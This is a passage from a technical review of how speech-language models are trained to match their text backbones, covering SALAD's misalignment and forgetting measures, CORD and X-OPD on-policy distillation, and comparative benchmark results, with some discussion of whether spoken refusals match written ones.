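A method of this kind can teach only the distinctions that its labels make. Two recordings with the same description have the same target, so if the labels omit a hesitation or a tremor, a perfectly trained student model will give the same answer with or without it. Wang and colleagues used five emotions and note that real speech has finer shades, which can change within an utterance. Cui and colleagues call their four attributes a proof of concept.

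On a later version of Dynamic-SUPERB with 180 tasks, DeSTA2.5-Audio scored below a plain cascade on phonetics and prosody and on voice and hearing disorders. Lu and colleagues attribute this to thin coverage in their training data, which more labels could fix. They also concede that some of what a voice conveys can't be adequately described in writing, so they propose learning from audio directly and from human preferences. Learning from human preferences would again require collecting people's judgments of speech, which response matching was meant to avoid.

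## SALAD: measuring how far speech answers drift from text answers

Test scores can show that a speech model answers worse than its text model, but not whether it misrecognized the speech or lost some of the text model's knowledge. In October 2025 Cuervo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, measured these two problems separately by comparing next-word probabilities on matched passages of text and speech. They did this across training runs that differed in objective, data and length, which makes theirs the most careful measurement so far of how closely speech models match their text models. They then used the results to design a training method called SALAD, short for "Sample-efficient Alignment with Learning through Active selection and cross-modal Distillation", where "alignment" means matching speech and text.

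### Misalignment and forgetting

BLSP, AudioChatLlama and DeSTA2.5-Audio kept the backbone frozen, but Cuervo and colleagues did not, so its behaviour on text could change. For the measurements they used the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which has had no instruction tuning. Speech training can damage an unfrozen model by making it respond to speech differently from text, or by changing how it responds to text.

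Write $Q$ for the original text model and $P$ for the speech-adapted one. Let $w$ be a written passage up to some point, and $c$ the same passage with some stretches replaced by speech. Cross-modal misalignment is

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid c)\big)\big],$$

and forgetting is

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid w)\big)\big].$$

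Misalignment compares the adapted model with itself, once reading and once partly listening. Forgetting compares the adapted model with the original while both read. (The paper writes sums over a corpus, but its published values, such as 0.13, make sense only as averages per predicted word.)

A model could score perfectly on either measure and still answer very differently from the original text model. If speech training removed a model's refusals in both speech and text, its misalignment could still be zero. A model with a frozen backbone has zero forgetting, even if it understands speech badly.

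Forgetting and misalignment also don't add up to the total drift. Suppose the original model refuses a written request with probability 0.9, while the adapted model refuses it with probability 0.8 in writing and 0.6 in speech. Forgetting is then 0.04 nats and misalignment 0.09, but the divergence between the original model on text and the adapted model on speech is 0.23. The total is larger than the sum because both drifts lower the probability of refusal. If they had moved it in opposite directions, they would have partly cancelled.

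### Next-word prediction against distillation

The training examples were passages that alternated between text and speech, with 10 to 30 written words, then 5 to 15 spoken words, and so on. The model had to predict the written words. BLSP and AudioChatLlama asked the text model for a reply, but here the text model and the speech model both continued a document.

Cuervo and colleagues trained with a blend of two losses:

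$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next word}}.$$

The first loss is the forward KL divergence from $Q(\cdot \mid w)$ to $P(\cdot \mid c)$, the total drift in the example above. Minimizing it trains the listening model to match the reading model's probabilities for the next word. The second is the ordinary language-model loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that came next. The researchers tried $\alpha$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 0 is plain next-word prediction and 1 is pure distillation.

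They also varied the speech. One set, called narrow speech here, contained 141,612 hours of real recordings from the audiobooks of LibriHeavy and the conversational English of Emilia. These are among the largest public speech collections, but when the researchers sorted the content into 64 topics, most of it fell into a few. For the other set, called broad speech here, they had a synthetic voice read 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages used to train text models. Each run used between 2 and 12 billion training tokens.

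The speech encoder was Mimi, a small encoder that processes sound as it arrives. Encoders like Whisper's produce vectors that are closer to text, but they need later audio, which a live assistant cannot wait for. Cuervo and colleagues describe Mimi as a worst case for speech–text matching and expect the findings to carry over to better encoders.

### What the two measures predict

For every run, the researchers measured misalignment and forgetting on unseen FineWeb-Edu passages and tested the model on written and spoken versions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The benchmarks cover common sense (StoryCloze, HellaSwag, PIQA), school science (OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge) and knowledge of many subjects (MMSU).

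On the models trained with narrow speech, misalignment alone predicted 75% of the variation in speech scores ($R^2 = 0.75$), and forgetting alone predicted 74% of the variation in text scores. Both figures are cross-validated, meaning that each run was predicted from a line fitted without it. Each measure was specific to its own mode, since adding forgetting to misalignment barely improved the prediction of speech scores (a partial $R^2$ of 0.05), and adding misalignment to forgetting did not improve the prediction of text scores.

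The relationship is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because longer training raises speech scores regardless of other factors and accounts for some of the 75%. When Cuervo and colleagues held the objective and training length fixed, misalignment accounted for about a third of the remaining variation, while training length had a partial $R^2$ of 0.87. Text scores varied very little across the runs, so forgetting was predicting small differences in them.

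One exception was plain next-word training on broad speech, which gave higher speech scores than training on narrow speech, although its misalignment was higher than that of the distilled models. A model can evidently get better at spoken questions without getting closer to its text mode. The voice may have helped raise the scores, because the researchers used the same synthetic speaker for the broad training speech and the spoken tests.

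### Why plain training drifts

Misalignment grew as the model trained on more data with plain next-word prediction on narrow speech, but fell with any amount of distillation. Broad speech lowered the misalignment of plainly trained models, though it still grew with training. Forgetting rose a little with training under every objective, and most under plain prediction.

The loss functions may explain this. Plain prediction doesn't compare the model's predictions for speech with its predictions for text. If speech in training nearly always comes from an audiobook or a video, the model lowers its loss by predicting similar content whenever the input is speech, and its predictions for speech move away from its predictions for text. Distillation uses the same recordings but takes its target from the text model, which was trained on far more varied text.

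A later system, TextPro-SLM, suggests how much a backbone can lose without such a target. When Cui and colleagues trained it only on labelled voice tasks, without the text model's replies, its average gap to the text model rose from 0.7 to 13.3 points. TextPro-SLM still received a transcript, so the rise must come mostly from forgetting rather than mishearing.

### The residual

Under distillation, misalignment fell along a curve that is common in machine learning:

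$$M = E + B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, $B$ and $\beta$ describe how fast the curve falls, and $E$ is the level it approaches but never goes below. More data of the same kind can shrink only the second term. Cuervo and colleagues fitted the curve for each objective and estimated how many tokens would bring it within 5% of $E$.

| Training speech | Share of distillation ($\alpha$) | Residual $E$ | Tokens to come within 5% of $E$ |
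|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.25 | 0.32 | 4.9 billion |
| Narrow | 0.50 | 0.21 | 2.1 billion |
| Narrow | 0.75 | 0.16 | 6.0 billion |
| Narrow | 1.00 | 0.13 | 47.6 billion |
| Broad | 1.00 | 0.04 | 268 billion |

The table has no row for plain prediction because its misalignment never levels off. Each increase in the share of distillation in the loss lowers the remaining misalignment but slows convergence near the end. The blended losses train the speech model to match a mixture of the text model's predictions and the actual wording of the recordings, so even a model that minimized them would differ somewhat from the text model.

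With pure distillation on narrow speech, the fitted curve gives a misalignment of about 0.166 after 2 billion tokens, 0.144 after 12 billion and 0.139 after 24 billion. Doubling the budget to 48 billion would lower misalignment by only about 0.003. Changing the speech from narrow to broad lowers the residual misalignment by 0.09, thirty times as much. Training on more audiobooks therefore will not close the gap, because the model would hear ordinary words it can already recognise in more voices, but would rarely hear the vocabulary of chemistry or finance.

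The exact residuals are uncertain. The 0.04 is an extrapolation to more than twenty times the 12 billion tokens used in the longest runs. The printed value of $B$ for broad speech also can't be right, since it implies that about a million tokens would be enough, not 268 billion, but this looks like a misprint that doesn't affect $E$. More importantly, the researchers measured misalignment on FineWeb-Edu passages in the same synthetic voice, so the model trained on broad speech had already been trained on both the topics and the voice. The difference between 0.13 and 0.04 therefore can't be attributed to topics alone.

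In *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, another study from Apple, Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that topics matter. They began with more than 10 million hours of audio from the web, about 70 times as much as Cuervo and colleagues' recordings. It was still mostly entertainment, sport, religion and social life, because speech on the web is largely podcasts, interviews and talk shows. They added the missing science, health, education and finance with synthetic speech made from web pages.

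Udandarao and colleagues trained three versions of a 3.8-billion-parameter model by plain next-word prediction, without distillation, and compared each version's answers to written and spoken forms of the same questions. The reverse KL divergence between the written and spoken cases averaged 3.20 when the training passages switched between speech and text in chunks of about 19 seconds. It fell to 2.21 with chunks of about 5 seconds, and to 1.47 with synthetic speech added. Better data can therefore bring spoken and written answers closer even under the weaker objective, as it did for Cuervo and colleagues. These figures are much larger than SALAD's, but the two sets aren't comparable, because these use a different divergence, measured on answers to questions instead of web text. All three versions trained for the same number of steps, so the study doesn't show whether the answers would have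 drifted with more plain training.

### Choosing the extra one per cent

Converting an entire web corpus to synthetic speech would supply the missing topics, but it is expensive, and synthetic voices lack much of the expression of real ones. SALAD uses a small amount of synthetic speech, concentrated where the student's and teacher's answers differ most.

The first stage uses only distillation on the narrow speech and runs for 24 billion tokens, by which point the curve is nearly flat. One batch in three is ordinary text, a common precaution against forgetting.

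For the second stage, the researchers divided the 10 billion tokens of web text into 128 clusters of similar passages. They synthesised a small sample from each cluster and measured the divergence $M_k$ between the text model reading it and the speech model listening to it. They then drew passages to synthesise from cluster $k$ with probability

$$p(k) \propto p_{\text{web}}(k)\, M_k^{5},$$

where $p_{\text{web}}(k)$ is the cluster's share of the web text. A cluster with twice the disagreement of another of equal size supplies 32 times as many passages. The total came to 1% of the natural speech, or about 1,400 hours. The model trained on it for 1.9 billion more tokens, in equal parts with natural speech and plain text.

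An early version of this procedure picked the wrong clusters. The largest disagreements were often on academic citations, web addresses and passages in other languages, because the synthetic voice garbled them and the recordings no longer matched the text. Cuervo and colleagues transcribed the synthetic speech with Whisper and discarded the 19 clusters with the most errors. Among the remaining clusters, they found no meaningful correlation between transcription errors and disagreement.

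The second stage raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average speech score from 68.5 to 72.0. To measure how much of this gain came from selecting the passages, the researchers repeated the stage with passages drawn at random from the web text. Their published scores for that run average 70.3. About half of the gain came from having any broad speech, and the other half came from the selection, nearly all of it on three tests.

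| Test | Stage one only | Random passages | Selected passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 65.5 | 71.9 | 76.7 |
| MMSU | 47.3 | 49.5 | 52.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 75.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| StoryCloze | 75.5 | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| HellaSwag | 68.8 | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| PIQA | 78.3 | 78.1 | 78.1 |

The first three are about science and other technical subjects, and the last three are about everyday situations that audiobooks already cover. The procedure sampled molecular biology more than any other topic, and the largest significant gains within MMSU were in subjects such as biology and chemistry. This is good evidence for the topic explanation, because the procedure did not use the tests to make its selection.

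Using an exponent of 10 or 30 instead of 5 made selection too aggressive. The method then helped only at the smallest budget, 0.1% of the natural speech, and did worse than random selection at larger budgets. The number of clusters had little effect.

Because the second stage and the tests used the same synthetic speaker, Cuervo and colleagues also ran MMSU and OpenBookQA in other voices, all synthetic. With a male voice from a different synthesiser, the model scored 52.4 on MMSU and 74.3 on OpenBookQA, so at most a small part of the gain depended on the speaker.

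### The gap across systems

Cuervo and colleagues compared the finished SALAD models with four other speech models and with cascades of Whisper and Qwen2.5. They gave every model one to five worked examples before each question and reported results for the prompt format that worked best for it. The table shows each system's averages over the six tests. The last column shows the loss on written questions, so a negative number is a gain.

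| System | Score on speech | Text–speech gap | Loss on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 2.2 | – |
| Whisper + Qwen2.5-3B | 73.8 | 2.5 | – |
| SALAD-3B | 72.0 | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| SALAD-7B | 75.4 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 53.7 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 63.4 | 20.1 | 13.6 |
| DiVA (8B) | 52.6 | 26.1 | 3.0 |

Differences of a few tenths are not meaningful here, because averaging the published gaps for the six tests gives 4.4 for SALAD-3B and 6.4 for SALAD-7B, while the printed averages are 4.6 and 6.2.

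The cascades came closest to the text model, as expected, because they pass it a transcript. SALAD-3B and Qwen2.5-Omni, an Alibaba model trained on a far larger private collection of audio, have similar gaps for different reasons. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 3.3 points on written questions and another 1.7 points between text and speech, so about two thirds of its gap is forgetting. SALAD-3B had no measurable loss on written questions, so its whole gap is between text and speech. The gap for GLM-4-Voice, an open model trained on large amounts of synthetic speech, is also mostly forgetting. SALAD's pattern is better for keeping a text model's trained behaviour, because what it loses in speech is still there when the user types.

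SALAD-7B answers more spoken questions correctly than SALAD-3B, but it falls further short of its text backbone because that backbone is better than SALAD-3B's. Cuervo and colleagues also trained SALAD-7B with learning rates ten times lower, so the comparison doesn't show that bigger text models are harder to match.

### DiVA's 26 points

DiVA did worst by this measure, although people had preferred its answers to Qwen2-Audio's. Cuervo and colleagues themselves raise a doubt about this result. Held and colleagues reported freezing Llama 3 8B, but the weights they released appear to derive from Llama 3.1 8B and don't match Meta's checkpoint for that model either. A frozen backbone should score exactly as the original does on written questions, but the released DiVA scored 3.0 points lower. If the comparison used Meta's base version instead of the instruction-tuned one, that may fully explain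 the mismatch, but the paper leaves this open.

This affects only a small part of the 26.1 points. The released model scored 75.7 on written questions and 52.6 on spoken ones, a gap of 23.1 points that we can measure without knowing which model it was built from. Uncertainty about its ancestry matters more for tests of refusals. If the public DiVA refuses less than Llama 3, we can't be sure that speech caused the difference, since the text behaviour may have changed too.

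The size of the gap also depends on how the questions are asked. Cui and colleagues tested DiVA against Llama 3 8B without worked examples, on five of the same tests and one other, and found the 36.4-point gap mentioned above. On PIQA, which offers two choices, DiVA fell from 70.0 in the first study to 35.6 in the second, well below guessing, while on StoryCloze it rose from 68.6 to 82.1. These swings come from the question format. DiVA trained on short single sentences, so long spoken questions with answer options were very unlike its training data. The short questions in Held and colleagues' user study were much closer to it. DiVA still scored tens of points below its backbone in both sets of tests, and neither set included the kind of requests an assistant usually gets.

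### What an average gap leaves out

All six of SALAD's tests are multiple choice, and the model answers by assigning a probability to each option, without writing anything. Longer reasoning widens the gap between speech and text answers. Qwen2.5-Omni's average gap was 3.1 points on Cui and colleagues' ordinary tests, but 19.7 when they gave it spoken mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens. The gap was 7.9 points on elementary problems, 18.7 at high-school level and 32.6 at college level.

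Even among reasoning tasks, the gap varies widely. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compares written and spoken versions of four kinds of puzzle. The gap was zero on following directions, 3.2 points on the order of adjectives, 8.0 on sport and 37.6 on working out who is lying from a chain of statements. On that last task the score fell from 89.6 in writing to 52.0 in speech, which is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question. A model with a modest average gap can therefore have lost one ability almost completely, and that ability could be refusing harmful requests.

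SALAD's experiments can't settle whether a speech model inherits a text model's alignment, because they use base models, which haven't been trained to refuse requests or be polite. Cuervo and colleagues also left out tests of instruction following, because base models don't reliably follow instructions.

The researchers also tested free writing by having SALAD-3B and its backbone each continue 300 openings from audiobooks. They compared the continuations on fluency, repetition and ratings from another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No difference was statistically significant, and the median rating was 7.5 out of 10 for text, natural speech and synthetic speech alike. However, Claude's instructions were more lenient for speech. The researchers told it to forgive small changes to names when the opening was a recording, and speech input tends to cause such errors.

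Some evidence suggests that closeness between a base model's speech and text predictions survives its later training as an assistant. Udandarao and colleagues gave three of their base models identical instruction tuning on spoken conversations. GPT-4o-mini then compared their written answers to 804 spoken requests with those of a reference model. The model whose speech and text predictions had been furthest apart won 42.6% of comparisons, the middle one 44.3% and the closest one 47.4%. We would expect this order from inheritance, but the synthetic data may have taught the closest model more about answering questions as well as bringing its speech and text predictions together. The requests came from a general helpfulness benchmark, so the result concerns the quality of answers, not refusals.

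The distillation loss would work with an instruction-tuned teacher, but the passages would have to change. Educational web pages contain almost no refusals, so a model could match its teacher closely on all of them and still treat a spoken request for a weapon differently from a typed one. SALAD's selection step could search for disagreement on harmful requests as it does on molecular biology, but Cuervo and colleagues did not try this.

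SALAD also takes every measurement on text the model didn't write. At each position the model sees the correct words so far and predicts the next one. An assistant continues from its own words, so a small early difference can lead it into sentences that the training passages never contained. Cao and colleagues make this objection to SALAD and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which they class as off-policy. They argue that a model trained this way never learns to recover once its own reasoning has gone wrong.

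## CORD and X-OPD: letting the text model correct the speech model's own answers

Cao and colleagues see exposure bias as a weakness of SALAD and DeSTA2.5-Audio. The student trains only on answers the teacher wrote, so it is never trained to recover from its own mistakes.

A small slip can throw off much of an answer this way. Suppose a student has a 0.5% chance of going off course at each word, and its answers are 200 words long. About 63% of its answers then contain a slip. If the student gets back on course at the next word, it spends an average of one word per answer off course. If it never gets back, the average is 74 words.

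Refusals pose a similar problem. When a text model reliably refuses a request, its answers open with a refusal, so a student trained on them gets no examples that open with "Sure" and then refuse. In early 2026, teams at Baidu and Tencent tried to remove this bias by having the speech model write the answers and a text model score them.

### How on-policy distillation works

The student takes a recording and generates an answer, drawing each word at random from its own probabilities. The teacher then receives the transcript, followed by the student's answer as though the teacher had generated it. In one pass, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next word at every position in the answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The updated student answers the next batch of recordings, so the training answers change as it improves.

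The simplest version scores only the words the student chose. If $y_t$ is the word at position $t$, its score is

$$A_t = \ln T(y_t) - \ln S(y_t),$$

where $T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely.

In the earlier example, the teacher refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 and the student refuses with probability 0.6. If the student complies, its first word scores $\ln(0.1/0.4) = -1.39$. If it refuses, the score is $\ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41$. Weighted by how often the student does each, the average is $-0.31$, which is the reverse KL divergence with its sign changed. Raising the average score therefore lowers the reverse KL without comparing probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

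This correction is most dependable at the first word. Once the student has written "Sure, here is how", the teacher is scoring words that follow an opening it would hardly ever have produced, and it may well give further compliance a high probability even if it would have refused the request itself. On-policy training should therefore make the student less likely to start complying, but it may do less to teach the student to stop once it has started.

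### CORD: the model's own text mode as teacher

*CORD* (2026), the Baidu study, needs no second model. The teacher is the speech model itself, reading the transcript. For a recording $x^a$ with transcript $x^t$, the divergence at each word of the spoken-mode answer is

$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^a, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^t, y_{<t})\big).$$

SALAD's cross-modal misalignment compares the same two modes, but it uses forward KL on web text. Here the divergence is reverse KL, computed on answers the model has just produced from speech.

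Because one model plays both roles, the teacher and student share a vocabulary and a style, but the student can inherit only what the text mode has kept. In *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-Audio, one of the two models the Baidu team trained, on typed requests from VoiceBench. It scored 64.5, while its backbone, Qwen-7B-Chat, scored 68.3. CORD can't recover the points Qwen2-Audio had already lost. The teacher also shares the student's weights, so it can shift during training, and the Baidu team does not report text-mode scores afterwards.

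### Where speech and text part

Before choosing a loss, the Baidu team measured $D_t$ for each word in Qwen2-Audio's answers to spoken questions from MMSU, the multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Four fifths of the words had a low divergence, 0.23 or less, while a small number had far larger values. Those were mostly the letters of the answer options and words that steer the argument, such as "Therefore" and "answer".

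The paper shows two answers word by word. The divergence at the chosen letter was low in the correct answer and high in the wrong one, where it was already high at several early words, including a stock phrase beginning "We refer to". The Baidu team concludes that the disagreement starts early and continues through to the final choice.

The evidence that divergence concentrates in decisive words is better than the evidence that it concentrates in early ones. A word's position accounts for about 2% of the variation in its divergence (the correlation was $-0.139$). However, a multiple-choice test makes the option letter decisive by design. In a conversation, the closest equivalent may be the few words that commit the model to refusing or complying, but the measurements didn't include requests that the model might refuse.

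CORD's loss puts extra weight on both kinds of word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^a)}\Big[\sum_t w_t D_t\Big].$$

The weight $w_t$ is the product of two factors. The first is 2 for the twenty words with the largest divergence and 1 for the rest. The second falls steadily from 2 at the first word to 1 at the last. If the first word is among those twenty and the last word is not, the first therefore counts four times as much as the last.

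A second loss scores whole answers. The model writes four answers to each recording, and a separate judge model gives each one a reward of 1 if it agrees with the text-mode answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training favours answers that score above their group's average. If three of the four agree, each of those gets $+0.25$ and the fourth gets $-0.75$. When all four agree, or none does, the reward gives no training signal. The reward depends on agreement rather than correctness, so a spoken-mode answer that corrects a text-mode error earns 0, as intended when the goal is inheritance.

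### What CORD gained

The training data were 80,000 mathematics problems read aloud by a synthetic voice. For comparison, the Baidu team trained each model off-policy on answers its text mode had written, once by plain fine-tuning on the words and once by matching probabilities with forward KL. The table gives the gap in points between each model's score on speech and the original model's score on text. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

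| Model and training | MMSU | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, original | 8.42 | 17.59 | 19.74 | 15.25 |
| fine-tuning on text-mode answers | 7.99 | 19.30 | 6.79 | 11.36 |
| forward KL on text-mode answers | 7.69 | 20.58 | 4.42 | 10.90 |
| CORD | 6.40 | 16.02 | 4.27 | 8.90 |
| Step-Audio2-mini, original | 8.16 | 7.70 | 16.72 | 10.86 |
| fine-tuning on text-mode answers | 5.79 | 5.28 | 32.58 | 14.55 |
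| forward KL on text-mode answers | 7.35 | 7.92 | 13.90 | 9.72 |
| CORD | 2.84 | 2.26 | 12.91 | 6.00 |

CORD closes about two fifths of the gap in both models and is the only method that never makes any test worse. The paper reports that both models improved more on general knowledge than on mathematics, which would mean the training taught something broader than mathematics. Step-Audio2-mini did improve this way, but Qwen2-Audio's gap shrank by 15.5 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and by only about 2 on each of the others. Forward KL did almost as well as CORD for Qwen2-Audio on GSM8K.

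Step-Audio2-mini's text scores on MMSU and GSM8K are both listed as 60.47, which may be a copying error. If so, the gaps on one of those tests are all off by the same amount, but this wouldn't affect the comparison between methods.

The team tested versions of the method on Qwen2-Audio with parts removed, but none used the on-policy divergence alone, so the tests don't show how much of the gain comes from on-policy answers by themselves. The average gap was 10.90 points with forward KL on text-mode answers. With the on-policy divergence and the reward but no extra weights, it works out at 9.66, a little over a point lower. Adding the weights brought it down to 8.90. Training with the reward alone went well for 500 steps, then collapsed, and by step 1,000 the model's score on spoken GSM8K had fallen below where it started. Adding the divergence kept training stable for 3,000 steps.

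CORD also did less damage than forward KL to other listening skills. On MMAU, Qwen2-Audio averaged 60.8 before training, 60.0 after CORD and 56.9 after forward KL. With CORD, scores on music and sound held steady, as the Baidu team points out, but the score on speech fell from 58.7 to 55.4.

### X-OPD: a separate text model as teacher

Cao and colleagues at Tencent trained Qwen3-Omni with a separate teacher, the text-only Qwen3 model of the same size. Unlike CORD's teacher, it can restore what the speech model's text mode has forgotten.

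The student answers each request twice over, from the recording $s$ and from the transcript $x$, with four answers each time. There are two scores, which Cao and colleagues call advantages:

$$A_{\text{in-modal}} = \ln T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

$$A_{\text{cross-modal}} = \ln T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln S(y_t \mid s, y_{<t}).$$

For both scores, the teacher receives the transcript. The first score compares the teacher with the student when the student also receives the transcript, which helps counter forgetting. The second compares them when the student receives the audio instead. The total objective is a weighted average of the two scores, with equal weights by default.

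The 27,847 training requests came from two public text collections, one of general instructions and one of reasoning questions. Gemini rewrote them to sound like spoken language, and a synthetic voice read them aloud. The team discarded any recording in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong, leaving 232 hours of speech.

Three tests measured the result. BIG Bench Audio has 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. Audio MultiChallenge has 452 multi-turn conversations that test whether a model remembers instructions and stays consistent. VoiceBench covers general questions, instruction following and safety. The three baselines used the same requests. One trained on the datasets' own answers, another trained on the teacher's answers, and the third used generalised knowledge distillation (GKD) with forward KL.

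| Model and input | BIG Bench Audio | Audio MultiChallenge | VoiceBench | Average drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, text | 97.72 | 29.31 | 91.00 | – |
| Qwen3-Omni, speech | 85.67 | 23.57 | 89.22 | 11.29 |
| + dataset answers | 87.52 | 15.04 | 82.66 | 22.76 |
| + teacher's answers | 87.08 | 17.73 | 83.31 | 19.62 |
| + GKD | 84.26 | 18.13 | 83.03 | 20.23 |
| + X-OPD | 93.41 | 28.14 | 89.29 | 3.43 |

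X-OPD removes most of the gap, and every baseline widens it. The last column averages three relative drops, so a fall of 8.5 points on Audio MultiChallenge, where even the text model scores only 29, counts as a 29% drop. Without that test, the average drop is 7.1% for the original model, 9.8% after training on dataset answers and 3.1% after X-OPD. The order is the same, but the differences are much smaller.

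X-OPD hardly changed the VoiceBench score, which was already within two points of the text model's. VoiceBench is the only one of the three tests that includes harmful requests, but Cao and colleagues publish only its overall average. *CORD* does not test refusals. So neither study shows whether scoring the student's own answers brings spoken refusals closer to written ones.

Training on text alone cut the speech drop from 11.29% to 6.91%. Much of what looked like a listening problem was evidently forgetting in the language model, and repairing it for typed requests also repaired it for spoken ones. Training on speech alone cut the drop to 5.08%, and training on both cut it to 3.43%.

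A stronger teacher did not help. The speech drop was 5.55% with the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which beats the small teacher on all three tests. Cao and colleagues suggest that a student learns better from a model near its own level, whose answers it could plausibly have written. An assistant trained this way may therefore be unable to learn the judgment of a much better text model.

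After X-OPD, the model still scored 3.4 points lower on spoken BIG Bench Audio questions than on typed ones. Cui and colleagues argue that methods like CORD, X-OPD and SALAD mainly improve training without changing the form in which speech reaches the language model, which they consider the more basic cause of such gaps.

### Does off-policy distillation hurt?

The baselines' failure is hard to reconcile with earlier work. Training on a frozen backbone's own answers worked well for BLSP-KD and DeSTA2.5-Audio, and forward KL narrowed the average gap in both of CORD's models.

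The study by Wang and colleagues is the closest to X-OPD in design. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni off-policy on about 45,000 synthetic spoken questions, with the text-only Qwen2.5-7B as teacher. Both models come from the same company as X-OPD's student and teacher but are one generation older. Training on the datasets' own answers lowered the student's spoken VoiceBench score from 75.08 to 71.25. Training on the teacher's answers raised it to 75.66, and adding a stage of 22,000 typed questions raised it to 77.19. The teacher scored 82.81, so off-policy distillation closed about a quarter of the gap.

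One possible cause is that Qwen3-Omni had little room to improve. It was less than 2 points below its text model on VoiceBench, while Qwen2.5-Omni was nearly 8 points below its own. BLSP and DeSTA2.5-Audio were bound to gain from any sensible training because their adapters conveyed nothing at the start, but both Omni models had already finished their speech training. If a model loses a few points of polish in a short round of training on fixed answers and gains a few points of something else, the training will help the weaker model and hurt the stronger one. This explanation fits both results, although neither study tested it.

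Another possible explanation is that the teacher was no longer the student's exact backbone. Qwen3-Omni's language model had changed during its training on other kinds of input, so Qwen3's answers were slightly foreign to it, and the DeSTA2.5-Audio experiments found that foreign targets do harm. In both Tencent's study and Wang and colleagues', the datasets' answers, which are the most foreign, did worst overall. But this doesn't easily account for the difference between the studies. On Cao and colleagues' three tests, Qwen2.5-Omni reading text fell 14.5% short of its text model, and Qwen3-Omni only 5.5%. By that measure, Qwen2.5-Omni, which benefited, had drifted further from its teacher than Qwen3-Omni, which was harmed.

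The amount of data might also matter. X-OPD had fewer than 28,000 requests, and an off-policy student sees one fixed answer to each, while an on-policy student writes a new one every time. But one pass through that many requests in batches of 256 is only about 109 updates, and Cao and colleagues used a small learning rate, so the harm is surprisingly large. On MMAR, a test of reasoning about sound, music and speech, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 60.3% with the datasets' answers, 59.9% with the teacher's and 60.0% with GKD. X-OPD's default version kept 69.3%.

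Such similar losses from different targets suggest a shared cause that has little to do with who wrote the answers. The baselines ran in a different software framework from X-OPD. Cao and colleagues say they kept the settings consistent, but a difference in how the two frameworks format conversations, for example, could cause losses like these. The paper describes GKD as training on the student's own answers, but doesn't say whether its GKD baseline did. If it did, training on those answers was not enough by itself to prevent the losses.

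CORD provides a fairer comparison because its off-policy baselines and on-policy method use the same student, teacher and training problems. On-policy training still does better, by 2.0 points on one model and 3.7 on the other, though these figures include any contribution from the weights and the reward. The gains are useful, but much smaller than the difference between 3% and 20% in the X-OPD table.

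### Whose answers, and how fresh

In off-policy training, unlike on-policy training, the teacher writes the answers and the answers stay the same throughout. These studies do not separate the effects of these two differences. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, separates them using text models and competition mathematics. The student wrote one answer to each problem before training began, then trained on those saved answers with the same objective as on-policy distillation.

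The saved answers did better than fresh ones in 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs, by up to 13.6 percentage points, and cut training time by up to a factor of 11.4. Replacing them with answers the teacher had written made results worse in both pairs tested. The students learned more from their own answers, which supports the idea behind exposure bias, but the results don't support the assumption that those answers must be fresh.

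Whether fresh answers work better than saved ones depends on how similar the two models are at the start. Zhao and colleagues took the 64 most likely next words of each model at every position in the student's answers and calculated the share that the two lists had in common. Where this overlap was around 60%, saved answers gave clearly better results. Fresh sampling helped only at high overlap, and the correlation between overlap and the advantage of saved answers was $-0.73$. In badly matched pairs, the student's answers grew longer during training and came to include text the teacher would never have written, for which the teacher's scores were unreliable. The same problem arises when a refusing teacher has to score the later words of a compliant answer.

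This may explain why X-OPD gained nothing from a larger teacher. In the NVIDIA study, overlap with a 1.7-billion-parameter student fell as the teacher grew, from 62.5% at 4 billion parameters to 59.8% at 30 billion and 56.9% at 235 billion.

A speech model and its own text mode should be among the best-matched pairs available. CORD's finding that four fifths of words diverge by 0.23 or less suggests this, although the Baidu team didn't measure overlap. If the two are well matched, fresh sampling is probably worth the extra compute in CORD. It may be less worthwhile in X-OPD, where the teacher is a separate model. Neither team tried training on saved answers, which would take little compute to test.

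The student also has to be competent before it can learn from its own answers. When Zhao and colleagues started from a model without instruction tuning, its saved answers were too poor to learn from, and freshly sampled answers worked better. A model with a newly attached speech adapter is in a worse position because it can't yet understand the request. This is a good reason to train first on the text model's answers, as BLSP and DeSTA2.5-Audio did, and only afterwards on the student's own. CORD and X-OPD both started from speech models that were already trained.

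### Adoption

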